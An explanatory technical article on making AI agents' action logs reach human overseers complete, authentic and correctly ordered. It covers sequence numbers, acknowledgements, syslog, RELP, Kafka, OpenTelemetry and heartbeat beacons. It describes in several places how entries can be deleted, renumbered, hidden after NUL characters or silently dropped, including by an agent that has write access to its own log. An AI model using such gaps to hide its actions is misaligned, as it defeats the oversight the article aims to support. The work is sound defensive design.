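# Verifying that AI agents' action logs reach human overseers complete and in order

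## What makes an agent's log complete and correctly ordered?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. Its overseer, the person or team responsible for checking what it did, seldom watches it work and usually relies on a log. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets, with each entry describing one event. That definition doesn't require a log to include every event or to list events in the order they happened.

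A lost log entry often does no harm in ordinary computing. *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009), which specifies a common format for sending event messages between machines, notes that nobody may notice the loss of a status update, but the loss of a more critical message can leave administrators unaware of a serious problem. When an agent's log loses an entry, that entry may be the record of an email that nobody wanted the agent to send.

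Several programs stand between the agent and its overseer. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that runs it and carries out its tool calls. The harness usually writes the log too, but not always accurately. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that one widely used harness leaves some of the model's replies out of its log. The recorder is the program that writes entries and sends them on, and it may be part of the harness or separate from it. A collector receives and stores the entries on the overseer's behalf. Syslog allows the recorder and collector to run on the same machine, but then whoever controls that machine controls both copies of the log.

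Suppose a law firm asks its agent to summarise a contract for an outside adviser. The agent makes eight tool calls, one after another, and the recorder numbers the entries to match:

1. It lists the files in a folder.
2. It opens the contract.
3. It opens a letter about the contract.
4. It writes a summary to a new file.
5. It emails the summary to an address outside the firm.
6. It opens a confidential file on the firm's fees.
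7. It adds a note to the internal case record.
8. It deletes the summary file.

### Five stages at which a record can fail

Entry 5 has to pass through five stages before the overseer can read it. The first is capture, in which the recorder turns an action into an entry. The model produces a tool call with a recipient and an attachment, the harness passes it to the mail program, and the recorder logs it. If the recorder never receives the call, no later stage can supply the missing entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder they built to intercept tool calls, but they explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. Their design protects only the events that reach the recorder.

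Capture also depends on what counts as an action. Bindschaedler and his co-authors count tool calls, approval decisions, requests to other agents and outside effects such as a file write, so one email could produce more than one entry. Counting is harder with a shell, because a single command can start a script that sends fifty emails, and a recorder that logs commands will write one entry for all of them.

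The recorder then stores the entry locally, in memory or on the disk of the machine where the agent runs. If the machine crashes after the email goes out but before the recorder writes the entry to disk, or if the disk is full, the entry is lost. Anyone who controls the machine can also change the file.

During transmission the network may drop the entry, deliver it late or damage it, and syslog doesn't acknowledge receipt to the sender. A syslog receiver may also truncate or discard messages longer than it supports. It must accept messages of up to 480 bytes and should accept up to 2,048, but an entry that contains the whole text of an email could easily exceed the receiver's limit. Truncation removes the end of the entry, so if the recipient is recorded after the body text, it will be lost.

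Storing logs centrally creates other ways to lose entries. Some collectors write to a circular file, which overwrites old entries when it fills up, and Gerhards warns that an attacker can fill a collector's disk with false messages. Routine maintenance can also lose entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a teaching case about a document agent in which an hour of a server's log disappears during a storage migration, and the auditor can no longer tell whether one email had the approval that the firm's policy required.

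The last stage is display, where the overseer's screen may show only part of entry 5 even though the collector holds it undamaged. Many programs treat the NUL character, a byte with the value zero, as the end of a piece of text, so an attacker can hide information by placing it after one. Backspace characters can make other parts of an entry unreadable. An agent's entries may be more exposed to this than most, since they often contain text from web pages or incoming mail. A filter that hides "routine" entries can also keep information from the overseer, even without an attacker.

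### Six properties, and how they come apart

A log is complete if every action in a stated scope has an entry and the overseer holds every such entry. The scope is needed because no log covers everything a computer does. Somebody can check whether a log covers "every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March", but they can't check whether it covers "everything the agent did" until somebody defines what counts as an action.

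Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the recorder wrote them. A log can have integrity without being complete. In another part of the case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's log passes its cryptographic checks and lists three outside emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, the server through which all the firm's external email must pass, lists four. The fourth may have gone out by a route that the recorder did not cover, its entry may have disappeared from the log later, or somebody other than the agent may have sent it from a shared account. A log can also be complete but lack integrity, for example if all eight entries are present but someone has changed the address in entry 5 to a colleague's.

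Authenticity means that an entry comes from the recorder it names. Suppose another program on the network sends the collector eight entries under the recorder's name, and nobody alters them afterwards. The entries have integrity in the narrow sense that they are unchanged since they were written, but they are not authentic, because the recorder didn't write them.

A log is correctly ordered if its entries appear in the sequence in which the actions happened. Suppose the agent emails something outside the firm (entry 5) and then opens the confidential fee file (entry 6). If entry 5 reaches the collector after entry 6, the log may still be complete and every entry authentic, but it will look as though the agent opened the file before sending the email.

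Duplicate entries do not lose information, but they can make an overseer overcount. If a collector receives the entry for one email twice, an overseer who counts entries will count two emails. Discarding every entry that looks like an earlier one would not fix this, because an agent can send the same email twice, and then both entries are correct. A sequence number, which rises by one with each entry, distinguishes the two cases because a copy of an entry has the same number as the original, while the entry for a second email has a new one.

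Timeliness means that entries arrive soon enough for the overseer to act on them. A perfect log that arrives the next morning is good enough for an investigation, but too late for the overseer to stop the agent from deleting the file in entry 8. Checking entries quickly can also weaken authentication. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) describes a collector that checks entries in near real time and keeps each one in a queue until the matching signature arrives. When the queue is full, the collector removes the oldest entry, so a genuine entry can go unverified because its signature arrived late.

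These properties overlap, and one fault can break two of them at once. The eight-entry log can go wrong in at least seven ways:

| What goes wrong | What the overseer holds | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| The network loses entry 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Completeness |
| The recorder sends entry 5 twice | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Absence of duplicates |
| Entry 5 arrives after entry 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, 7, 8 | Order |
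| Someone edits entry 5 | 1 to 8, with a false recipient in 5 | Integrity |
| Someone deletes entry 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Integrity and completeness |
| The recorder never writes an entry for the email | 1 to 7, with the fee file now at 5 | Completeness |
| The network loses entry 8 | 1 to 7 | Completeness |

Some of these faults look the same to the overseer. The numbers skip from 4 to 6 whether entry 5 was lost or deleted. If the recorder never writes an entry for the email, its counter does not rise, so the numbers run from 1 to 7 without a break, just as they do when entry 8 goes missing. Someone who can delete entry 5 from the recorder's own file may also be able to renumber the later entries, which again leaves the numbers running from 1 to 7.

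Even a log with all six properties may contain false entries. Auditors distinguish completeness from occurrence, which means that the recorded events took place. If the recorder adds a ninth entry for an email the agent never sent, every real action still has its entry and nobody has tampered with the log since.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Three cryptographic tools help an overseer check entries. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length; SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter of the recipient's address gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. An overseer who already holds the fingerprint of entry 5 can therefore recompute it later to see whether the entry has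 changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so a fingerprint stored beside the entry in the same file doesn't protect against someone who edits the entry and replaces the fingerprint to match.

Hash functions also work on exact bytes, so two programs can write the same event with its fields in a different order and get different fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore define one standard way to encode every event as bytes before they hash it. Mismatches can also be accidental. If a relay, a machine that forwards messages between recorder and collector, shortens an overlong entry, the collector cannot validate it.

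A message authentication code adds a secret key *k*, which the recorder and the collector share. For each entry *m*, the recorder computes a code *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) and sends both *m* and *t*. The collector recomputes the code with *k* and compares the results. Someone on the network who alters the recipient in entry 5 cannot produce the matching code without the key. NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* calls such a key symmetric because the same secret is used for an operation and its counterpart. The collector can therefore forge codes as well as check them. If the firm and its overseer later disagree about entry 5, an outside judge cannot tell from the code which of them wrote it.

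The recorder creates a digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, so a third party can check an entry without being able to forge one. In the scheme of Kelsey and colleagues, the sender periodically sends a signed block that lists the hashes of earlier messages in numbered order, so one signature covers many entries. Kelsey and colleagues warn, "Any party that controls a private key can sign anything it pleases." A valid signature on entry 5 shows the overseer which key was used to sign it, but not whether the email was sent.

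None of these tools reveals a missing entry when applied to each entry separately. If entry 5 disappears along with its code or signature, the other seven still pass verification.

### Who has to be trustworthy

If entry 5 is missing from a log, the cause may be a congested network, an intruder on the line or the recorder itself. What the overseer can conclude from the gap depends on which of these causes are possible and whom the overseer trusts.

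The mildest assumption is that all faults are accidental. Networks lose, repeat, delay and reorder messages, and machines crash. The overseer trusts the recorder, the collector and the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) not to cheat, and distrusts only the equipment. Numbering messages and resending lost ones can handle many of these faults, and even a simple checksum without a key will catch most accidental damage.

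An outsider who interferes with delivery is harder to deal with. The overseer still trusts the recorder and the collector, and must now also trust that both have kept their keys secret, but can't trust anything between them. The outsider can discard entry 5 to hide unauthorised activity, or alter it in transit. Gerhards describes another attack on plain syslog, in which the attacker records a machine's normal messages, takes the machine off the network and replays the messages with fresh timestamps, so that administrators see normal activity. Signatures expose altered timestamps if the collector has the right public key. An attacker who can substitute a different key at the start can rewrite the log and sign the result. To prevent this, Kelsey and colleagues advise that an administrator check that the key belongs to the actual signer.

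The hardest case is a recorder or operator that misbehaves, because the party under suspicion is writing the log and its keys are no help. The overseer can trust only what lies outside that party's control. Zhao and colleagues distrust the agent and the team that runs it, but only in part. They assume that the agent and team may omit actions but never record ones that did not happen, and that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by other staff, accurately records whatever passes through it. Assuming that the operator never fabricates entries is generous, and Dai and colleagues also test harnesses that do.

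Bindschaedler and colleagues assume instead that the machine is trustworthy until an attacker takes it over. From then on, the attacker can edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers. Their defence requires at least one of these to have stayed out of the attacker's reach: published fingerprints of the log, the verifiers' keys and any outside watchers, or a copy of the log stored elsewhere before the takeover. Even then, it protects only entries written before the takeover, because the attacker can afterwards write any new entries it likes, with valid fingerprints.

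An overseer can distrust the agent and still trust the recorder if the agent can act only through tools that the recorder intercepts and cannot reach the recorder's files or keys. If the agent has a shell on the same machine and permission to write to the log file, the overseer should treat the recorder as one that may misbehave.

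## How does each entry arrive once and in sequence over an unreliable channel?

When faults are accidental, the recorder and the collector can correct most of them between themselves. The network may lose entry 5, deliver it twice or deliver it after entry 6, but the collector should still end up with one copy of it, between entries 4 and 6. The recorder numbers each entry, keeps a copy and resends it if no acknowledgement arrives in time. The collector acknowledges what it receives, discards duplicates and holds entries that arrive early until the ones before them arrive.

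Without these measures, even a fairly good network loses entries from most long logs. If it loses 1% of messages at random, all eight entries of the law firm's log arrive with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. For a log of a thousand entries, the probability is about 1 in 23,000.

### One entry at a time

Bartlett, Scantlebury and Wilkinson, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, published one of the earliest solutions in 1969. Engineers now call it the alternating-bit protocol, because its sequence number is a single bit that flips between 1 and 0:

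1. The recorder sends entry 1 with the bit set to 1, keeps a copy and starts a timer.
2. The collector expects a 1, so it stores the entry and returns an acknowledgement marked 1. It now expects a 0.
3. When the acknowledgement arrives, the recorder deletes its copy and sends entry 2, marked 0.
4. If the timer runs out first, the recorder sends the same entry again with the same bit.
5. If the collector receives a bit that it doesn't expect, it discards the entry as a copy but acknowledges it again.

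The repeated acknowledgement in step 5 is necessary. If entry 1 arrives but its acknowledgement is lost, the recorder sends entry 1 again. If the collector discarded the copy without replying, the recorder would keep resending it forever.

One bit is enough if the network keeps messages in order, because the recorder never has more than one entry outstanding and the collector only has to distinguish a repeat of the last entry from the next one. If the network can reorder messages, one bit is not enough. Suppose the recorder sends entry 1 twice and the second copy is delayed. Entry 2 arrives normally, and the collector now expects entry 3, whose bit is 1. If the delayed copy of entry 1 arrives then, its bit is also 1, so the collector stores it as the third entry and acknowledges it. The collector then discards the real entry 3 as a duplicate.

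Adding a few bits to the sequence number makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Lynch, Mansour and Fekete proved in *The Data Link Layer* (1988) that if a channel can reorder messages arbitrarily, no protocol with a finite set of labels can deliver everything correctly. The numbers have to keep growing, unless both ends have reliable clocks and there is a known time after which every message has either arrived or been lost. This adds little overhead to a log. At a thousand entries a second, a 32-bit counter runs out after about 50 days, but a 64-bit counter lasts for more than 500 million years. An overseer wants permanent numbers anyway, so that "entry 5" still refers to the same entry a year later.

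### Sending several entries before the first acknowledgement

The alternating-bit protocol is slow because the recorder must wait for each entry to be acknowledged before sending the next. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the recorder can send at most 20 entries a second. That is plenty for logging an agent that summarises a contract, but it may not be enough for logging every program started by a shell script or for serving hundreds of agents.

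A sliding window removes most of the waiting. The recorder may have up to *W* unacknowledged entries at once, and each time the collector acknowledges the oldest, the window moves forward and the recorder may send another. With a window of 64 and the same round trip, it can send 64 / 0.05 = 1,280 entries a second if the network and the collector can keep up.

The collector can acknowledge entries in two ways. A cumulative acknowledgement gives the number of the next entry the collector expects, so "5" means it holds entries 1 to 4. Lynch and her co-authors say that HDLC, a standard protocol for a link between two machines, works this way. If one cumulative acknowledgement is lost, the next one covers the same entries. But if entry 5 is missing, the collector can only keep repeating "5" while entries 6, 7 and 8 arrive, and the recorder may send all four again. A selective acknowledgement names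 the individual entries that have arrived, so the recorder can resend only the missing ones.

Suppose the recorder sends all eight entries in quick succession, as it might after a short network outage. The window is eight entries, and the collector acknowledges each entry separately. The network loses entry 5 and the acknowledgement of entry 6.

| Step | Message | What happens to it | In the collector's log | Held back | Copies the recorder keeps |
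|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entries 1 to 4 and their acknowledgements | All arrive | 1–4 | None | None |
| 2 | Entry 5 | Lost | 1–4 | None | 5 |
| 3 | Entry 6 | Arrives early | 1–4 | 6 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | Acknowledgement of 6 | Lost | 1–4 | 6 | 5, 6 |
| 5 | Entry 7 | Arrives early | 1–4 | 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 6 | Acknowledgement of 7 | Arrives | 1–4 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 |
| 7 | Entry 8 | Arrives early | 1–4 | 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 8 |
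| 8 | Acknowledgement of 8 | Arrives | 1–4 | 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6 |
| 9 | Entry 5 again, after its timer runs out | Arrives | 1–8 | None | 5, 6 |
| 10 | Acknowledgement of 5 | Arrives | 1–8 | None | 6 |
| 11 | Entry 6 again, after its timer runs out | Arrives, and the collector discards it | 1–8 | None | 6 |
| 12 | Acknowledgement of 6 | Arrives | 1–8 | None | None |

The recorder sent ten messages to deliver eight entries. It didn't need to resend entry 6, but nothing it had received showed that the entry had arrived. If each acknowledgement had also carried a cumulative number, the acknowledgement in step 10 would have confirmed every entry up to entry 8, and the recorder could have cancelled the timer for entry 6. TCP, which carries most traffic on the internet, combines cumulative and selective acknowledgements in this way.

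After step 6 the recorder no longer has a copy of entry 7, although the collector hasn't yet added it to the log. The collector must therefore store the entries it holds back as safely as those in the log. Until entry 5 arrives, the collector can either show the overseer nothing after entry 4 or show entries 6 to 8 immediately and mark the gap. If it shows nothing after entry 4, the overseer sees a log without gaps but learns late that the agent has opened the fee file.

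*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the sender numbers its events without breaks and the receiver holds a later number but not an earlier one, the earlier event must exist. Checking for such gaps gives no false alarms as long as the sender is trustworthy. A gap shows only that an entry is missing, though, since the network may still deliver it. A lost final entry leaves no gap, so it needs a different remedy.

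Resending adds little traffic. Suppose the network loses 1% of messages in each direction, independently. An attempt succeeds if both the entry and its acknowledgement arrive, which has probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The recorder therefore sends each entry 1 / 0.9801 times on average, or about 1.02 times. The collector receives 1.01 copies on average, so it discards about one copy per hundred entries. The chance that three attempts all fail to reach the collector is one in a million. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for example when a cable fails or a router restarts, so a recorder that gives up after three quick attempts will fail more often than this.

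### Why "exactly once" needs two mechanisms

No protocol can make the network carry each entry exactly once, because a recorder that receives no acknowledgement can't determine whether the entry or its acknowledgement was lost. A recorder that never resends gives at-most-once delivery, which can lose entries, and one that resends until it receives an acknowledgement gives at-least-once delivery, which can duplicate them. "Exactly once" describes the log that results when the collector removes duplicates from at-least-once delivery, although sellers of messaging software sometimes promise "exactly-once delivery".

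If entries go into the log strictly in order, the collector needs to store only the highest number it has accepted. If it accepts them out of order, it must also store which later numbers have arrived. In both cases, it should discard a repeated entry only after checking that its contents match those of the entry already accepted under that number. If two entries numbered 5 differ, the recorder has reused a number or somebody has interfered, and the overseer needs to see both entries.

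The recorder has to put a sequence number inside each entry rather than rely on the connection's numbering. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, point out that a network can suppress the duplicates it creates itself, but not those that an application creates by retrying. Suppose the recorder sends entry 5 over one TCP connection, the connection breaks, and the recorder resends the entry over a new one. TCP treats the second copy as new data, so the collector can recognise it as a duplicate only by the number inside the entry.

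Kekatos and colleagues apply the same principle in their monitoring system. Each event carries a permanent identifier, and the receiver removes replayed events before evaluating anything, so a replay can't inflate a count.

### Endpoints that forget where they were

Sequence numbers work only if both programs keep them through a crash. Suppose the recorder keeps its counter in memory and crashes after the collector has stored entries 1 to 4. The harness keeps running, and the recorder restarts its counter at 1 and sends the email, the opening of the fee file, the note and the deletion as entries 1 to 4. A collector that checks only the numbers discards all four as duplicates and acknowledges them. The recorder then deletes its own copies, and the log ends just before the email with no gap in the numbers.

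The recorder can avoid this by writing each entry and its number to disk before sending it, and keeping them until the acknowledgement arrives. The collector should also write an entry and its number to disk together before it acknowledges them. If it acknowledges first and crashes before writing, the recorder deletes its copy and the entry is lost. If it stores the entry and then updates the highest number in a separate file, a crash between the two steps leaves that number out of date, and the collector will store the next copy of the entry as well.

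Some machines have no storage that survives a crash. A harness often runs in a container, an isolated environment whose files usually vanish when the operator deletes it, and a relay may keep entries only in memory. It might seem that a restarted program could simply ask the other side where they had got to. Lynch and her co-authors proved that no such exchange is reliable if both sides can forget. John Spinelli reached a very similar result independently, and the four of them published a joint paper in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1993. The result rests on these assumptions:

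- A crash returns an endpoint to a fixed starting state, with nothing remembered.
- The channel can lose messages, although it delivers the rest in the order in which the sender sent them.
- A message can take any length of time to arrive.
- The protocol handles every message in the same way, whatever its contents.

The proof constructs two histories of the same protocol: history A, in which every entry has arrived, and history B, in which one is still outstanding. A series of crashes and leftover messages puts both endpoints into equivalent states in the two histories, so they behave the same way afterward. A correct protocol must eventually deliver the outstanding entry in history B, but it would then also deliver an entry in history A, where none is outstanding, so the protocol cannot be correct in both.

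Varghese and Jayaram (2000), in *The Fault Span of Crash Failures*, explain how a sender on a real link could mistake a lost entry for a delivered one. A sender that has just restarted usually sends a greeting and waits for a reply. If an old reply from before the crash is still in transit, the sender takes it for an answer to the new greeting. It then sends an entry, which the network loses, but an old acknowledgement with the right number arrives and the sender concludes that the entry is safe. A run of badly timed crashes can fill the link with these old replies. Each restarted endpoint responds to old messages as if a new session had begun and produces a slightly longer part of a normal exchange, until the link contains a full set of old replies.

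Varghese and Jayaram also extend the result beyond simple delivery. If endpoints lose their memory when they crash and links can lose messages, crashes can drive any protocol into any combination of endpoint states and messages in transit, as long as each part of the combination could occur on its own. They compare the effect to arbitrary memory corruption.

The result applies only if all of its assumptions hold, and engineers have avoided it in several ways. Lynch and her co-authors note that a single bit of storage that survives crashes is enough to make one published start-up procedure correct. A restarted program can also wait until every old message must have expired, as the routing protocol of the ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet) did, but the wait is noticeable on a large network. Or it can pick a random session number that is very unlikely to match an old one. However, a machine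 that derives its "random" number from its own address will pick the same number after every crash.

These remedies let the protocol restart correctly, but they don't recover entries that existed only in a crashed recorder's memory. To keep those entries, the recorder needs a real disk or a store outside the container, not just one durable bit.

New session numbers also leave the overseer with several streams to check. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* that nobody can call a range of records complete without good grounds for saying which stream it belongs to and where that stream ends. If the recorder crashes and begins session 2 at entry 1, the overseer can tell this entry from session 1's entry 1. But the overseer can't tell whether session 1 ended at entry 4 or entry 6 unless the recorder saved its last number and reports it after restarting.

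### What an acknowledgement confirms

The recorder needs its own acknowledgements even though TCP already has them. TCP numbers the bytes it carries, resends lost ones and delivers them in order without duplicates. But the operating system on the collector's machine sends TCP's acknowledgement when the bytes reach its own memory, which may be before the collector has read them. If the collector then crashes, runs out of disk space or rejects the entry as too long, TCP will have acknowledged an entry that was not stored.

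"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (Saltzer et al.) describes the same problem on the ARPANET, which told a sender whenever it had delivered a message to the destination machine. This was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the destination had acted on the message. The paper's end-to-end argument, drawn from cases like this, is that only the applications at the two ends of a connection can fully implement a function such as reliable delivery. Building that function into the network can improve performance but can't replace the check at the ends.

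"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The disk may return the wrong data, a program may copy it incorrectly, the network may lose part of it, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these threats. The paper proposes that the receiving program write the file to disk, read it back, compute a checksum and send that checksum to the sender for comparison. Similarly, a log collector would acknowledge entry 5 only after writing it to disk, and would return a hash of what it stored.

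They also report a case from MIT in which checks on each link weren't enough. Gateways between local networks verified a checksum on every packet they received from one another, so programmers assumed transmission was reliable. But one gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its memory, where no checksum protected it. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printed listings.

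Reliability in the network is still useful. If a recorder sent a thousand-entry log as a single file over a network that loses 1% of messages, and restarted whenever the final check failed, it would need about 23,000 attempts on average. Resending individual entries avoids this. Saltzer and his co-authors treat such measures as a matter of performance, and think it is probably not worth pursuing a negligible error rate below the application.

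Many organisations send log entries to a central collector through a nearby relay, which makes it more important to know who sent an acknowledgement. If the recorder deletes its copy of an entry when the relay acknowledges it, the relay may hold the only copy for a while. Kekatos and colleagues tested the effect of destroying such a relay, using the monitoring software for a surveillance swarm of four robots whose missions a language model plans. They modelled the network in software and, under each of three designs, destroyed a relay and the events it hadn't yet forwarded at six different times.

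When the robots deleted events as soon as the relay acknowledged them, the monitor did not reach a final verdict on the mission in any of the 18 runs. It reached one in all 18 when the robots kept each event until the final receiver acknowledged it, because they could then resend it.

It also mattered which machine numbered the events. If the relay did, its numbering was lost with it, and its replacement started a new sequence with no visible gap. When events were deleted once the relay acknowledged them, the loss stayed hidden for the remaining 22 monitoring steps of the mission. When the robots numbered their own events, it stayed hidden for 7 steps, until the affected robot's next report arrived. So the recorder should number each entry itself, as close to the action as possible, and every relay should pass that number on unchanged.

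Resending didn't slow the system down much. In a separate test with live messaging software, Kekatos and colleagues measured a median delay of 3.7 milliseconds over 1,000 events. On a link that dropped 10% of messages, the median rose to 42 milliseconds, and the system lost none of the events it had accepted.

### Syslog, RELP and Kafka

Common logging systems implement different amounts of this machinery, and syslog over UDP has almost none. UDP sends each message as a separate packet, without acknowledgement or resending, so the sender cannot detect that a packet was lost. Packets can be lost even after they reach the collector's machine, if they arrive faster than the collector reads them and the operating system runs out of space to hold them.

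Syslog over TCP is much better while the connection lasts, but syslog itself still has no acknowledgement. If the collector fails, the recorder's next write often appears to succeed, because the recorder's operating system has only copied the entry into a buffer. Once the connection fails, the recorder has no way to determine which recent entries arrived. It can continue with the next entry and risk a gap, or resend the recent ones and risk duplicates. Signed syslog adds numbers that let the collector detect gaps and duplicates, but it doesn't make the recorder resend anything.

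Gerhards, who wrote the syslog specification, designed the Reliable Event Logging Protocol (RELP) to close this gap. RELP runs over TCP and gives each message a transaction number. The collector replies with the same number, and the sender keeps the message until that reply arrives. After a broken connection, the sender reconnects and resends everything that the collector hasn't acknowledged. The transaction numbers start again with each session, so the collector can't use them to recognise a message from an earlier session and may record it twice. In rsyslog, the logging program for which Gerhards developed RELP, the collector acknowledges a message after placing it in a queue. That queue is in memory unless an administrator configures it to use the disk, so by default a crash can still destroy an acknowledged message.

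Apache Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on several servers at once, also removes duplicates. Its "idempotent producer" (a producer is a program that sends messages, and an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing) attaches three numbers to each batch:

- The producer identifier, which a Kafka server assigns, shows which sender the batch came from.
- The epoch rises when a new instance of the same sender takes over, so the servers can reject a late message from the old instance.
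- The sequence number counts messages within each partition, the unit in which Kafka keeps messages in order.

If a server receives a batch it already holds, it confirms the batch again without storing it twice, and if a batch skips ahead, it returns an error. A restarted sender normally receives a new identifier and counts from zero, so the servers will accept a resent entry as new. A developer can give the sender a permanent name so that it keeps its identifier and the epoch rises, but the sequence still starts again. The recorder therefore needs to put its own number inside each entry, even when it uses Kafka.

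| Method | What confirms an entry to the sender | After a broken connection | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syslog over UDP | Nothing | There is no connection | The loss of any entry, unnoticed |
| Syslog over TCP | Nothing (TCP confirms only bytes) | The sender must guess what arrived | Loss or duplicates around each break |
| RELP | The collector's software | The sender resends unconfirmed entries | Duplicates, and loss if the collector queues entries in memory |
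| Kafka's idempotent producer | The servers that hold up-to-date copies | The sender resends, and the servers discard copies | Duplicates after the sender restarts |

Kafka can also confirm an entry before it is on disk. By default, its servers rely on having several copies and let the operating system decide when to write each one to disk. The entry survives if a single server fails, but it may be lost if a power cut stops all of them at once. Kafka's sender also gives up on a message after two minutes by default and reports an error to the program using it. If the recorder ignores this error, the entry is lost.

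### Where OpenTelemetry discards entries

Much of the software that traces AI agents builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of libraries for collecting data about running programs. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation, such as a tool call, with its start and end times. The spans from one task form a trace. Engineers designed OpenTelemetry mainly to help developers find faults and slow operations, and for that purpose it's better to lose some records than to slow down the program. An overseer who uses the same data as evidence may therefore be missing some records.

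Records can be lost in the queue between the program and the network. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* sets a default queue size of 2,048 log records, which the library sends in batches of up to 512, waiting one second between batches and allowing 30 seconds for each to go through. OpenTelemetry's *environment variables*, the documentation for its Python library, gives the same queue and batch sizes for spans. When the queue is full, the library drops new records. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Environment Variables Reference*, published by a company that sells monitoring software, warns that this happens silently, with missing spans under load as the only symptom.

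A single stalled connection can fill the queue. Suppose a harness that runs many agents produces 100 records a second, and the collector stops responding. The first batch takes 30 seconds to time out, during which the harness produces 3,000 more records. The queue has room for 2,048, so it drops about 950. One agent working on a contract would never fill the queue, but a harness crash can still lose its records, because the queue is in memory. With the default delay, the record of an email sent in the last second before the crash may never leave the machine.

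To save money, many operators sample their traces, deliberately keeping only a fraction. OpenTelemetry by default keeps every trace unless a program earlier in the chain has decided otherwise, so an overseer has to check the settings of every program in the chain. If one of them keeps 10% of traces, the overseer will see about a tenth of the agent's tasks. The loss is hard to notice because spans have random identifiers and no sequence numbers. A span names its parent, the operation that started it, so a missing parent leaves a visible break, but a missing span for a tool call that started nothing else does not.

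Size limits can remove parts of a record. OpenTelemetry stores details such as an email's recipient as attributes, and by default it keeps at most 128 of them per span and discards the rest. The format has a field for the number of attributes discarded, so an overseer can see that something is missing. Each attribute can be any length by default, but if an operator sets a limit, the library cuts off the end of any command or email that exceeds it.

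OpenTelemetry's export protocol uses acknowledgements, and its exporters can resend a batch after a temporary failure. The specification allows for the duplicates this may create. But resending can't restore an entry that the OpenTelemetry library dropped before sending. If an overseer needs a complete log, the recorder should number each entry and write it to disk before passing it to OpenTelemetry. A dropped entry then leaves a gap in the numbers, and the recorder still has a copy.

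The recorder's disk can also fill up. Kekatos and colleagues describe two ways to handle this: silently delete the oldest entries, or refuse new ones and report the refusal. Only refusal preserves the sequence information that the receiver needs to find gaps. But if the recorder refuses an agent's entry, the agent must either be stopped or be allowed to act without a record.

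## How can an overseer tell a quiet agent from a missing log?

Sequence numbers can't reveal that a log's last entry is missing, because no later entry arrives to show the gap. If the law firm's agent deletes the summary file and entry 8, which records the deletion, is lost, the overseer has the same log as if the agent had stopped after entry 7.

Resending doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the collector receives nothing while the link is down, just as it would if the agent had finished. An attacker who blocks the link can prolong this indefinitely. An empty overnight log is ambiguous in the same way, since the agent may have been idle or its recorder may have lost its connection at midnight.

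### Why no closing exchange makes both ends certain

A result from the 1970s, known as the two generals problem, limits how far the recorder and the collector can solve this by agreeing, at the end of the task, that entry 8 was the last. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two divisions of an army camped on separate hills above an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

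General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so General B sends back an acknowledgement. But B knows that A won't attack without the acknowledgement, so B needs to know that it arrived, and A has to acknowledge it in turn. The exchange never reaches a point where both can safely attack, even if every message gets through.

To prove this, suppose some plan works, and choose the working plan that needs the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other must attack whether or not the message arrives. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of plan. A plan with no messages can't work either, because B would never hear of the attack.

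By the same argument, a firm can't guarantee that its recorder shuts down if and only if the collector has closed the log as complete. Real protocols offer weaker guarantees. Under FIX, a messaging standard for electronic trading published by the FIX Trading Community (2020), the side that wants to end a connection sends a logout message and waits for one in return. If none arrives, it disconnects anyway, after a recommended wait of twice the interval between routine messages.

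Halpern and Moses explain that each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. First B knows the plan, then A knows that B knows it, and so on. The overseer needs only the first level, whereas the generals need every level at once. A single message stating that the recorder has issued eight entries is therefore enough, provided it arrives. The recorder can keep sending that message without ever being certain that the overseer has received it.

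### What a beacon commits the recorder to

A beacon is a message of this kind, which the recorder sends at regular intervals even when nothing has happened. In the design of Kekatos and colleagues, each beacon carries the highest sequence number issued so far, *h*, and the time at which the recorder sent it, *u*. If the recorder is honest and its timestamps never run backwards, the beacon commits it to two claims:

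- Every entry with a timestamp of *u* or earlier has a number no higher than *h*.
- No entry issued later will have a timestamp of *u* or earlier.

An overseer who has entries 1 to *h* therefore has everything the recorder wrote up to time *u*, but still cannot see actions the recorder never captured.

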